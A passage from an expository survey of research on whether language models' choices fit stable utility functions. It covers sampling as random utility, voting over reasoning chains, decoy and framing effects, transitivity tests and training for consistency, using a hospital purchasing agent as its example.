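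*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) shows that softmax sampling is a random utility model. It gives the same probabilities as adding random noise to each logit, in proportion to the temperature, and taking the highest total. Every token a model samples, including the next word of a poem, can therefore be described as the choice of a maximiser with noisy utilities, so this description is no evidence that the network weighs outcomes. The logits can also change whenever the prompt does, so the softmax rule doesn't guarantee that the odds of A against B will stay the same when C is added to the prompt.

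An agent can follow Luce's rule perfectly without having much of a preference. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020) proves that the choice axiom holds exactly when the options that might be chosen are all optimal under a single preference and the chooser breaks ties consistently. Softmax gives every option some probability, so on this reading the agent is indifferent between A and B, and a 3 to 1 split between them is just how it breaks the tie.

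### A choice as an average over chains

When an agent reasons before it chooses, its probability of choosing option a is an average over all the chains of thought it might write:

P(a) = Σ P(r) · P(a | r)

The sum runs over possible chains r, P(r) is the probability of writing chain r, and P(a | r) is the probability of choosing a after writing it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue that one chain is therefore too little to show how a model decides. They asked Qwen3-8B 100 times per prompt whether to interview a job applicant. On the eight prompts they selected because the answers varied, the model said yes 46% of the time on average. The content of the chain affected the answer. For example, sentences describing the applicant as overqualified strongly favoured a no.

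Randomness in sampling the final answer token probably adds little to this variation. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to sample 64 answers to each of 198 graduate-level science questions. Even when a sample disagreed with the model's most common answer, its own answer was typically at least 780 million times as probable as the next option. Bahuguna infers that the reasoning chain had already determined the answer, though the experiment doesn't show at what point.

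An average of this kind may not obey Luce's rule, even if the agent obeys it after every single chain. Suppose half of the purchasing agent's chains focus on punctuality and half on price. After a punctuality chain, the agent favours A over B by 9 to 1, and after a price chain it favours B over A by 9 to 1. Now suppose a third option is added, either C, which matches A in price and reliability, or D, which is so unreliable that the agent never picks it. Seeing D reminds the agent of late deliveries, so 80% of its chains now focus on punctuality.

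| Suppliers on offer | Punctuality chains | Share of A | Share of B | Share of the third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 50% | 50% | 50% | – |
| A, B and C | 50% | 28% | 44% | 28% |
| A, B and D | 80% | 74% | 26% | 0% |

Adding C changes the odds of A against B from even to about 2 to 3, which violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. Regularity still holds, because A and B both lose share. Economists call a mixture of Luce rules a mixed logit, and *A Separability Foundation for Random Coefficients Logit* (2023) notes that it can approximate any random utility model. But this assumes the mixture is the same for every menu. An agent's chains depend on the menu, because the menu is in its prompt. Adding D, a decoy, raises A's share from 50% to 74%, which no random utility model allows.

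An agent with a stable preference can still violate regularity. In *A Random Attention Model* (2017), the chooser has one fixed ranking but considers only some of the options, and which ones it considers depends on the menu. A buyer who always ranks A above B, but often overlooks A, could order from A more often if adding D to the menu reminded them of A.

### Lowering the temperature of a whole chain

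Halving the temperature squares the odds for one token, but not for the conclusion of a chain. Suppose the agent's chain starts with price 60% of the time and with punctuality 40%. When it starts with price, the agent orders from B 60% of the time and from A 40%. When it starts with punctuality, the agent always orders from A. Overall, it orders from A 64% of the time.

| How the program samples | Share of orders to A |
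|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 64% |
| Temperature 0.5 for every token | 52% |
| Temperature near 0 for every token | 0% |
| Probability of each whole chain squared | 63% |
| Always the most probable whole chain | 100% |

If the 64% had come from a single draw, a temperature of 0.5 would have raised it to 76%. In the chain, the same temperature lowers it to 52%, because the agent becomes more likely to open with price before it reaches the choice. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that, in general, lowering the temperature token by token differs from raising the probabilities of whole texts to a power. The latter favours openings with few but likely continuations, such as the punctuality opening here.

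A few early decisions may account for much of the variation between sampled chains. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Zhou, 2026) observes that a chain typically contains only a few consequential decisions, such as which proof strategy to use, and that rewriting it from a random point mostly changes details. Zhou's method instead rewrites from points where the model's uncertainty about the next token rises sharply. On mathematics, programming and science questions, it did better than best-of-n with the same number of tokens.

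### Voting among chains

When chain-of-thought prompting was new, researchers usually took the most probable token at every step (temperature zero). Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed sampling many chains instead and returning the most frequent final answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it. With 40 samples per question, this method raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on school mathematics from 56.5% to 74.4%. The idea is that there are often several ways to reach the right answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different wrong ones. Voting can help in the example with two openings, where an agent at temperature zero always orders from B although nearly two-thirds of its sampled chains end with A.

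Voting is explicit optimisation, with the answers as candidates and the number of votes as the score. As the number of samples grows, the winner becomes the answer with the highest probability P(a) under the model's own distribution, which is not necessarily the answer with the highest utility. The table shows how often a majority is right when there are two options and the samples are independent.

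| Votes | Each chain is right 60% of the time | Each chain is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Voting makes the supplier that the purchasing agent chooses most often more likely to win, whether or not it is the better one. Suppose the agent chooses A in 60% of its chains. If an on-time delivery is worth 100, A has an expected utility of 35 and B has 40. A single chain then averages 37, and a majority vote over 11 chains lowers the average to 36.2. If an on-time delivery is worth 200, A has an expected utility of 130 and B has 120, and the same vote raises the average from 126 to 127.5.

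On hard questions, the most common answer is often wrong. Bahuguna found that a vote among 64 samples was less likely to be right than a single sample on 57% of the science questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 66% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen, because voting helped a lot on a few questions. Even when at least three-quarters of Qwen's samples agreed, the shared answer was right only about half the time. Both models are small and old, and neither has reasoning training.

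When a question has more than two possible answers, a right answer that appears in 40% of chains can still win the vote if the wrong answers are scattered. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested whether reasoning makes wrong answers less scattered by running two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when reasoning was on. For example, the chance of a match on competition mathematics rose from 10% to 19% for the larger model.

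Reasoning also made the models more accurate. The share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14%, which left fewer questions where concentrated errors could decide the vote. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so the overall benefit of voting changed little. Althoubi also tried giving more confident samples more weight, but none of the 280 combinations of method, dataset and model beat a plain majority vote after correction for the number of comparisons.

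Overriding the majority vote with further reasoning or checking has the same difficulty as self-critique. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) distinguishes overrides that correct a wrong majority answer from those that replace a right one. To correct a wrong majority answer, a method must find or produce the right answer and recognise when to prefer it.

### When no option is correct

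Buchanan and Foster point out that when a choice depends on conflicting ends, "no choice is correct in the abstract". A vote on whether the hospital should put punctuality before savings can be close or lopsided, but nobody can score it for accuracy. The vote shows which view the model reaches most often from this prompt.

Voting also gives each chain equal weight, however strong its reasons. If four chains in ten reject A because a contract with it might be illegal, and the other six choose A without mentioning the problem, A wins. Near-identical options can also split the vote. When C is added to A and B in the earlier example, B wins with 44%, although 56% of the chains choose one of the punctual suppliers, A or C. Someone has to decide whether to count A and C together, which becomes harder when the agent proposes actions in free text. Wang and colleagues limited their method to questions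 with a fixed set of answers, though they thought it could extend to open text with a good measure of whether two answers agree.

A vote also hides disagreement among the chains. If an agent chooses A in 60% of its chains and runs one chain per order, it will send about 40% of its orders to B over time. If it takes a vote of 101 chains for each order, it will send almost all of them to A. That makes the hospital's purchasing more uniform, but a manager who sees only the winner won't know that about 40% of the chains chose B.

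### Preferences read from token probabilities

In a July 2026 paper, Buchanan and Foster tried to measure models' preferences directly from their token probabilities. They tested 12 models without extended reasoning. The models chose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and standard deviation (a measure of risk), and had to answer with one token. Buchanan and Foster read the logits of the seven open models and relied mainly on repeated answers for the five proprietary ones, which included GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. They scored six conditions from 0 to 1.

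| Condition | What it requires | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Only the offered labels get any probability | 0.76 to 1.00 |
| Reflexivity | Two identical portfolios are equally likely | 0.00 to 0.84 |
| Monotonicity | A portfolio with more return and less risk is more likely | 1.00 |
| Continuity | Gradual changes lead through a point of indifference | 1.00 |
| Transitivity | Preferences don't run in a circle | 0.86 to 1.00 |
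| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding a worse third portfolio leaves the odds unchanged | 0.12 to 0.92 |

If the third portfolio changes the odds between the other two by a factor of k, the comparison scores 2/(1 + k). A score of 0.5 means that the odds tripled or fell to a third, and 0.12 means a change of about fifteenfold. Such shifts usually don't change which portfolio is favoured unless the two are close. The order of the options also matters more when they are close. When Buchanan and Foster swapped the positions of two portfolios designed to be equally attractive, the open models chose the same position both times in 42% of cases, but they never did so when one portfolio was better on both counts.

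Buchanan and Foster then fitted a utility function to the choices:

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return in per cent, σ is the standard deviation, and a higher β means more aversion to risk. Every model had a positive β, from about 0.003 to 0.011. Consider a portfolio with a return of 6% and a standard deviation of 15%, and another with 12% and 35%. At a β of 0.003 their values are 5.2 and 7.9, so the model should favour the riskier one. At 0.011 they are 3.1 and −3.1, so it should favour the safer one. A hospital that switched to another company's model could therefore get different decisions from the same instructions.

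The fitted preference can also depend on layout. When the same options appeared in a compact table, β for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.009 to 0.0002, making the model almost indifferent to risk. But Buchanan and Foster also trained a chosen preference into that model. With a target β of 0.0045, its β on new portfolios was 0.00456, and it treated identical portfolios almost equally.

All this concerns the choice a model makes before it reasons. In a smaller test, Buchanan and Foster let four open models explain their reasoning first. The bias towards one position grew in all four, and in one model it switched to the other position. Estimated risk aversion fell by more than 40% in two models and rose in the other two. A preference read from a single token before any reasoning is therefore a poor guide to what an agent will choose after deliberating. If Bahuguna is right that a chain of reasoning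 has usually settled the answer before the final token, that token's probability describes only one chain, and measuring the agent's preference requires an average over many.

### When there are enough votes

A fixed number of votes wastes samples on easy questions and may be too few for close ones. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (Singh and Chowdhury, 2026) presents a rule that stops sampling once one answer very probably accounts for more than half of the model's distribution.

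The program assigns each answer that appears an imaginary bettor, who starts with a capital of 1 and bets at even odds that the next sample will give that answer. If the answer's true share is half or less, these bets can't make money on average, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. With a permitted error of 10%, the program certifies the first answer to appear if its bettor's capital reaches 20, the second if it reaches 60, the third if it reaches 120, and so on. These thresholds keep the total chance of certifying an answer without a true majority at or below 10%, even though the program checks after every sample and the number of different answers isn't known in advance.

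In the settings Singh and Chowdhury used, the bettor can stake up to 80% of the capital, so seven identical answers in a row are enough. A close vote takes many more samples. With ideal bets, the capital reaches 20 after about 8 samples if the answer's true share is 90%, about 150 if it is 60%, and about 600 if it is 55%. A reward model, a network trained to score answers, helps set the size of the bets. A bad reward model slows the process but doesn't weaken the guarantee.

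Singh and Chowdhury use the same scores to combine voting with best-of-n. They weight each vote by exp(score/τ), where a very high τ gives a plain vote and a τ near zero gives best-of-n. On competition mathematics with a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, best-of-n fell from 71.4% correct with 32 samples to 69.8% with 512, while the weighted vote rose from 76.0% to 77.8%. With a limit of 24 samples, the stopping rule used 15.6 on average and was as accurate as a weighted vote of all 24. With a limit of 512, it certified an answer to 65% of the questions, and 94.5% of those answers were right.

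If the rule certifies an order from A, the hospital learns that more than half of the agent's chains would probably end that way, which is meaningful even when neither supplier is the correct choice. If the program reaches its limit first, it returns the answer with the most weighted votes, but the hospital could send the order to a manager instead. Singh and Chowdhury warn that when a model is confidently mistaken, the rule will quickly certify its wrong answer. If 90% of the purchasing agent's chains rely on the same outdated delivery record for B, the rule will usually stop after about a dozen samples, and more votes wouldn't correct the record.

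## Whether the choices fit one stable utility function

A vote among many reasoning chains can show the hospital which supplier its purchasing agent favours for one order, but not whether the agent's choices across different orders are consistent with one another. If the agent had a single stable utility function, the same utilities would explain its choices on Monday and on Friday, between two suppliers and among five, and no matter which supplier was listed first.

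### What a representation theorem shows

Under a representation theorem, choices meet certain conditions if and only if they maximise some objective. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem about gambles is an example. Levine notes that its utility function is unique apart from its zero point and unit, much like a temperature scale. For choices without risk, only the order matters, so utilities of 3, 2 and 1 describe the same preferences as 100, 7 and 0.

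An agent's choices can fit a stable utility function even if the agent doesn't use one to choose. For example, an agent that always orders from the highest available supplier on a printed list chooses consistently by reading the list, without calculating any utilities.

Even so, Andrews (2026) argues in *Revealed Rationality* that these theorems are useful for testing language models, because researchers can compare a model's choices with one another without knowing the right answers. The conditions are sufficient as well as necessary, so if the choices satisfy them, the same data contain no violations of that standard of rationality.

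One such condition is transitivity, the rule that preferences never run in a circle. An agent can violate it while giving a sensible reason for each choice. Suppose supplier M charges 50 and delivers on time in 88% of cases, between A (60 and 95%) and B (40 and 80%). The agent considers a price difference of 10 too small to matter but thinks 20 is worth saving.

| Choice | Price difference | Reason | Order goes to |
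|---|---|---|---|
| A or M | 10 | More punctual | A |
| M or B | 10 | More punctual | M |
| A or B | 20 | Cheaper | B |

No set of numbers can put A above M, M above B and B above A. A broker could also exploit an agent with these circular preferences. If the agent has a contract with B and will pay 1 each time it moves to a supplier it prefers, it will move to M, then to A, then back to B, losing 3 and ending with the contract it started with. Economists call this a money pump, and Levine gives it as a reason why competition might favour agents that look like maximisers.

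Revealed-preference tests check purchases for contradictions instead. Suppose the agent has 10 a week to spend on boxes of gloves and masks, and always prefers more of either.

| Week | Price of gloves | Price of masks | Bought | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 gloves, 4 masks | 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 gloves, 2 masks | 8 |

In week 1 the agent could have bought the week 2 basket and had 2 left over, so it apparently prefers the basket it chose. In week 2 it could have bought the week 1 basket and had 2 left over, so that choice implies the opposite preference. The generalised axiom of revealed preference rules out such contradictions, including those that arise only across a longer chain of purchases. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that purchases satisfy this axiom if and only if some utility function that rises with every good accounts for all of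 them.

Afriat also proposed a measure of how inconsistent purchases are. It shrinks the budgets used in the comparisons until the contradiction disappears. Here that happens just below 80% of the original budget, so the score is 0.8, while consistent purchases score 1. Andrews reports that Chen and colleagues found average scores above 0.997 for GPT-3.5 in 2023, higher than people achieve in comparable experiments. But their tests involved only two goods and fairly few budgets, which makes contradictions less likely to appear.

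### Choosing what one can justify

In *Reason-based choice* (1993), the psychologists Eldar Shafir, Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky proposed that people who face a hard decision look for reasons to justify one of the options, rather than consulting values they already hold. In one experiment, participants considered a custody dispute between two parents. The first was average in every respect. The second had a very close relationship with the child and a good income, but travelled a lot for work and had minor health problems. The second parent was chosen by 64% of participants who were asked which parent should get custody, and by 55% of another group who were asked which parent should be denied it.

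If people's preferences were fixed, the two figures would add up to about 100%, but they add up to 119%. The second parent gives people more reasons both to say yes and to say no, and the question determines which reasons they look for. A purchasing agent that reasons in words could likewise name the same supplier when one manager asks which to keep and another asks which to drop.

The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List turned the idea into a formal theory in a series of papers from 2013 onwards. Each option has properties, and in a given context only some of these motivate the chooser. The chooser also has a fixed ranking of bundles of properties. Slightly simplified, the chooser prefers x to y in context C when

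motivating properties of x in C > motivating properties of y in C

where > stands for "ranks above". Suppose the agent ranks punctuality above cheapness. When it buys for operating theatres, both properties motivate it, and it orders from A. When it buys for offices, only cheapness does, and it orders from B. Its preference between the suppliers has reversed, but the underlying ranking hasn't changed. The theory makes predictions only if someone can say in advance which properties will motivate the agent in which context.

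According to query theory, the order in which people ask themselves questions also matters. Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan (2007) studied why people ask more for a mug they own than others will pay for it. They proposed that owners first ask themselves what is good about having the mug, while buyers first ask themselves why they should keep their money. The reasons that come to mind first make it harder to think of reasons on the other side. When people answered the questions in the opposite order, the gap between owners' and buyers' prices largely disappeared.

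A language model doesn't forget its second set of reasons in this way, but the order could still matter because its early answers affect its later ones. An agent that first asks "What kind of situation is this?" may recall different facts about the suppliers than one that first asks "What are my options?"

### How a decoy supplies a reason

A decoy is an option clearly worse than one of the others but not worse than all of them. In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) used decoys when asking a model to hire a nurse. Nurse 1 has 3 years' experience of clinical decisions and 6 of patient care, while Nurse 2 has 6 and 3. The prompt states that both skills are equally important, so neither nurse is better. Nurse 3, the decoy, has 2 and 5, which is worse than Nurse 1 on both skills but better than Nurse 2 on patient care.

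A maximiser that adds up the years gets totals of 9, 9 and 7, and is indifferent between the first two nurses whether or not the third applies. An agent that collects reasons might instead give each nurse a point for every rival they beat on every skill.

| Applicants | Nurse 1 | Nurse 2 | Third applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | – |
| With Nurse 3 (2 and 5) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| With Nurse 4 (1 and 8) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

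The decoy, Nurse 3, breaks the tie between the other two applicants. "Nurse 1 is better than Nurse 3 in every way" is easy to write and sounds like a good reason to hire Nurse 1, although it has no bearing on whether Nurse 1 is better than Nurse 2. Psychologists call this the attraction effect. If adding Nurse 3 makes the agent more likely to hire Nurse 1, the agent's choices violate regularity.

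The last row of the table concerns a different context effect, called the compromise effect. People often favour an option more once it lies between two extremes. With Nurse 4 on the list, Nurse 1 is the balanced candidate, but counting points produces a three-way tie. Giving the skills different weights doesn't make Nurse 1 the sole winner. If clinical decisions have weight w, Nurse 2 gets 2w points, Nurse 4 gets 2(1 − w), and Nurse 1 always gets 1, so either Nurse 2 or Nurse 4 scores at least as high as Nurse 1. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) proves a similar result for a rule that ranks options attribute by attribute. That rule can produce the attraction effect but not the compromise effect.

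An agent that shows the compromise effect must therefore be using some other reason, such as "Nurse 1 has the most balanced experience". Whether that is true depends on who else applied. Dietrich and List allow for properties that an option has only in relation to its context, such as being the largest slice of cake, which a polite guest avoids taking.

### Decoys in older models

Valkanova and Yordanov tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on choosing candidates for six jobs, using every order of the candidates because the models strongly favoured certain positions in the list. Adding a decoy, a candidate slightly worse than the target, made the target more likely to win in all six jobs for GPT-3.5 and in five for GPT-4. For the remaining job, mechanical engineer, the effect appeared once the decoy had the same degree as the target. Warning the models about decoys did not remove the bias. GPT-4 also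 showed strong signs of the compromise effect. An applicant could exploit the attraction effect by submitting a second, slightly worse CV under another name.

A year earlier, *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) had compared language models before and after training to follow instructions. Its decoy tests used products such as phones, described by price and quality. The paper concluded that this training introduces or amplifies human-like biases, but its decoy results are mixed. Adding a decoy made Flan-T5 choose the target 20 percentage points more often when the target was the cheaper product, and 18 points less often when it was the more expensive one. A true decoy effect would have made the model choose the target more often in both cases. The results look more like a shift towards cheaper products when there are three on offer.

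A simpler explanation for some of these effects may be that decoy experiments appear in many textbooks, and a model recognises the set-up and continues it the way the textbook does. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 imitate real people, using each person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. With newly written materials, the imitations showed neither the attraction effect nor the compromise effect. They also tested the default effect, which is people's tendency to accept a preselected option. The imitations showed it strongly in a well-known published experiment but not in a new one, and Peng and colleagues think the models had probably learned the published result in training. Decoy effects in old models are therefore weak evidence about how a current agent would choose between real suppliers.

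### The same product in different circumstances

*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) reports a much larger test that changed the circumstances of a purchase instead of adding an option. The test used about 140,000 choices between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. It covered 100 products, from chef's knives to dish soap, and 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Before each choice, a sentence or two suggested either pleasure or practicality. For example, the buyer had either just earned a small reward or had no special reason to buy. In other cases, the buyer was paying either with a gift card or from a checking account.

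Every model chose the premium product more often after a pleasure cue than after a practical one, and the average model chose it more than twice as often. The earned treat had the largest effect, making premium choices about three and a half times as common as they were after its practical counterpart. The gift card had the smallest effect, increasing premium choices by 36%.

The experiment tests a theory by Pedro Bordalo and colleagues, in which people first categorise a problem and then pay more attention to the features that matter in that category. This resembles a decision logic that begins with "What kind of situation is this?" Sun and colleagues found good evidence of categorisation. They put eight other shopping problems before the question, and changing all eight from practical to pleasurable raised the premium share from 49% to 74% in the seven models tested. The cues also had the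 most effect on products that aren't obviously treats or necessities.

The second half of the theory, which predicts that a buyer in the mood for a treat will care less about price and more about quality, had much less support. Only 26% of the combinations of model and cue showed both changes, and 12% showed the reverse of both. So the cues moved the models' choices in the same direction as they move people's, but apparently through a different mechanism.

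More capable models were not reliably less affected by the cues. The two largest Qwen 3 models reacted less than the two smallest, but the largest Gemma 3 model reacted about three times as strongly as the smallest. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which both reasoned before answering, reacted more on average than the largest Qwen model. When Sun and colleagues turned on written reasoning in the four Qwen models, the effect of the cues didn't shrink in any and grew significantly in two. One would expect this if a chain of thought turns a cue into an explicit reason, such as "since this is a treat, quality matters more".

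Reacting to a cue isn't always inconsistent. A shopping assistant that hears about a small reward has learned something about what its user wants, and a good human assistant might also suggest the nicer jam. Sun and colleagues raise this possibility. The model would then have one stable aim, to please the user, and the cue would change its beliefs about how to do that. This explanation is less convincing for the gift card, because the prompt said that the buyer would keep any unspent balance.

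### The case for coherent utilities

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible outcomes, ranging from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then had 23 models say which of two outcomes they would prefer, many times over and in both orders. To these answers they fitted a model in which each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x):

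P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ converts the gap between the averages, measured against the noise, into a probability. It gives 50% for a gap of 0 and about 98% for a gap of 2.

This formula predicted the answers of larger models more accurately. Circular preferences among three outcomes were also rarer in larger models, and fell below 1% in the largest. Random choices would give 25%, because two of the eight possible answer patterns for three comparisons are circular. The utilities that larger models assigned to gambles were closer to the expected utility of the prizes. Probes also predicted the utilities from the models' internal activity, with greater accuracy in larger models.

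Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. This is some evidence that the utilities carry over to free choices, but they don't explain a large minority of the answers.

Another of their results fits poorly with a utility function that is stable over time. The value GPT-4o placed on money fell with delay along a hyperbolic curve, steeply at first and then more slowly, and such curves generally fitted larger models better than smaller ones. Suppose an agent divides any sum by 1 + 0.2t, where t is the delay in months. It prefers 1,000 now to 1,150 next month, which it values at only 958. If both payments are a year further off, it values them at 294 and 319, so it prefers the larger one. Once the year has passed, it will switch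 to the smaller one. The experiment compared only immediate with delayed money, so nobody observed such a reversal, but the fitted curve implies it.

Whether the choices fit one stable function matters most when researchers use the fitted function to infer values that a model never states. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. That is an alarming discovery about the model if its choices fit one stable function, but if they depend heavily on how the question is asked, the ratio may reflect the questions more than the model.

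### Strengthening one side of a comparison

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether such preferences extend to new cases. They took 100 of the outcomes used by Mazeika and colleagues and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each. For example, if the original outcome was that a threatened species survives in one reserve, a stronger version might be that it recovers across its whole range. They compared all seven versions with 30 unrelated outcomes. As an outcome gets better, a coherent model should never become less likely to choose it over the same alternative.

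When the models compared two versions of one outcome directly, they preferred the better version about 97% of the time. But when they compared these versions with the unrelated outcomes, only 59.5% of the seven-step sequences were free of reversals. A reversal means that a model can prefer an improved x to x, x to y, and y to the improved x, so its preferences are circular.

| Model | Free of reversals without reasoning | With reasoning |
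|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

GPT-5.4 was less coherent than its Mini version, so coherence did not rise steadily with size. Reasoning helped in most cases but lowered the score for GLM-4.5. It helped least where the models were least consistent. Without reasoning, 38% of sequences about personal freedom had no reversals, compared with 39% with reasoning. For sequences about living species, the share rose from 68% to 89%, although the two averages cover somewhat different sets of models.

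A sequence fails the test if the model chooses a better version just one time fewer in 20 trials than a worse one, even if the overall trend is clearly upwards. Trends were usually upwards, and a version's strength helped predict choices that Ajayi and colleagues had held back. But a model that always rejects an outcome, no matter how much it improves, passes perfectly. Claude Opus 4.6 had unusually flat sequences, which may account for part of its high score. The results show that a good fit to one set of comparisons can overstate how orderly a model's preferences are, but they don't show that models lack preferences.

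### Rankings that appear only in the average

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' moral choices are transitive in *Do large language models rank moral values?* and found that averaging can create an order that wasn't there. They asked five models which of two wrongs was worse, such as an act of disloyalty or a physical injury. Seven moral principles gave 21 pairs, which they presented at six levels of severity and in two orders, so each model produced 12 complete sets of choices, for a total of 60. They read the probabilities from the first token, with reasoning switched off.

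| What the choices had to fit | All five models | GPT-5.2 alone |
|---|---|---|
| One ranking, followed at least half the time for every pair | 36 of 60 | 10 of 12 |
| One ranking, followed at least 90% of the time for every pair | 8 of 60 | 6 of 12 |
| A mixture of rankings, one drawn at random for each choice | 13 of 60 | 5 of 12 |

The models' choices formed a ranking in 36 of 60 sets. If coin flips had decided each pair, only about 1 set in 400 would have formed one, because seven principles have 5,040 possible rankings but more than two million possible patterns of answers. The choices therefore had a good deal of structure, but it was fragile. Swapping which wrong came first changed the ranking, or how the set failed to form one, in 26 of 30 cases. In one of them, Grok moved physical harm from the worst offence to the second least bad.

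When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, a clear ranking emerged for four of the five models, with physical harm as the worst and disloyalty as the least bad. For three of those four, the averaged ranking matched none of the individual sets.

| Probability of choosing | First set | Second set | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| x over y | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| y over z | 90% | 40% | 65% |
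| x over z | 40% | 90% | 65% |

The first set of choices forms a cycle, with x chosen over y, y over z, and z over x. The second set forms the reverse cycle. Averaging the two gives a consistent ranking of x, then y, then z, which describes neither set.

Mazeika and colleagues also averaged over the two orders in which the options were presented. This is a reasonable way to cancel a bias towards one position, but it makes a model whose answer depends entirely on position look indifferent rather than inconsistent. An agent making a single purchase doesn't get the benefit of this averaging.

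### How both findings can be true

An agent can answer paired questions coherently and still show strong context effects. A test that offers only two options at a time can't detect a decoy effect. In the nurse example, an agent could be indifferent between Nurses 1 and 2 and prefer both to Nurse 3. Those preferences are transitive, yet the agent could still favour Nurse 1 whenever all three apply.

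As with Buchanan and Foster's portfolios, context matters most when two options are close. Suppose a cue adds 0.5 to the gap in the formula that Mazeika and colleagues used. If the gap was 0, the chance of choosing x rises from 50% to 69%, but if it was 2, the chance rises only from 97.7% to 99.4%. Many pairs drawn from 500 very different outcomes are probably far apart, whereas shops and suppliers tend to compete by offering similar value. Sun and colleagues found that cues had less effect when the model already had a clear preference.

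The result also depends on how researchers count inconsistencies. Seven moral principles contain 35 groups of three. If each group had an independent 1% chance of forming a circle, about 30% of complete sets would contain at least one. So a model can form circles in very few groups of three and still often fail to produce a full ranking of all seven principles.

Finally, choices can be orderly within each context but differ between contexts. The models that Sun and colleagues examined in this analysis responded sensibly to changes in price and quality under both kinds of cue. On average, doubling the ratio of the premium price to the standard price cut premium choices by 15 percentage points, and doubling the quality ratio raised them by 44 points. One could describe such a model as having one utility function for treats and another for necessities.

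One could also merge the separate utility functions into one by treating "jam as a treat" and "jam as a staple" as different outcomes. This always works, but a function that needs a separate entry for every context can't predict choices in a new one. For a purchasing agent, a function that distinguishes operating theatres from offices would be useful, but if it also depended on which supplier was listed first, it would be describing a flaw in how the agent chooses.

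### Training for consistency

Andrews proposes using violations of such axioms as a penalty in training as well as a test. A program could generate thousands of shopping problems, measure how far the model's purchases contradict one another, and adjust the model to reduce the contradictions. The same approach works for beliefs. If an agent puts the chance that B delivers on time at 80% and the chance that B is late at 30%, someone could sell it a bet on each outcome that pays 1 if it happens. The agent would pay 1.10 for the two bets and get back 1 whatever happened, and this guaranteed loss of 0.10 measures the inconsistency.

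There is some evidence that models can improve in this respect. Andrews cites work by Tak and colleagues, who found widespread violations of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, but considerably fewer in models that used more reasoning. This is compatible with the finding that reasoning can strengthen the effect of a shopping cue. Reasoning may help a model apply one standard consistently within a problem while also making it give more weight to how the problem is described.

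Andrews stresses that consistency doesn't make an agent's aims good, since a model could satisfy every axiom while maximising something terrible. Someone also has to decide which choices should agree. Andrews suggests giving the model a fixed role for each batch of problems, because a cautious pension adviser and a grocery shopper needn't share preferences. Within a batch, a violation is counted when rewording the same problem changes the answer. This rule is easy to apply when the rewording only changes the order of the suppliers, but harder when it adds that the gloves are for an operating theatre, because penalising a changed answer there would train the purchasing agent to ignore a fact it needs.

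## Whether such agents are predictable

An agent can be inconsistent and still easy to predict. If a manager knows that the hospital's purchasing agent favours whichever acceptable supplier comes first in its list, the manager can predict its orders even though no sensible utility function explains them.

A manager might want to predict the outcome the agent brings about, such as whether the operating theatres have gloves on Monday. They might also want to predict its next action, such as whether today's order goes to supplier A or supplier B, or the range of its behaviour over many runs, including how often it does something it should never do. Being able to predict one of these doesn't guarantee being able to predict the others.

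### Knowing the goal but not the moves

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Belief in Intelligence* that one can often predict where a process will end without predicting any of its steps. Suppose a friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can be confident that the car will reach the airport even though you can't predict its turns. You only need to know that your friend wants you to catch the flight, plans well enough and knows the city. Similarly, a weak chess player can predict that Garry Kasparov will beat a lesser grandmaster without being able to guess his moves.

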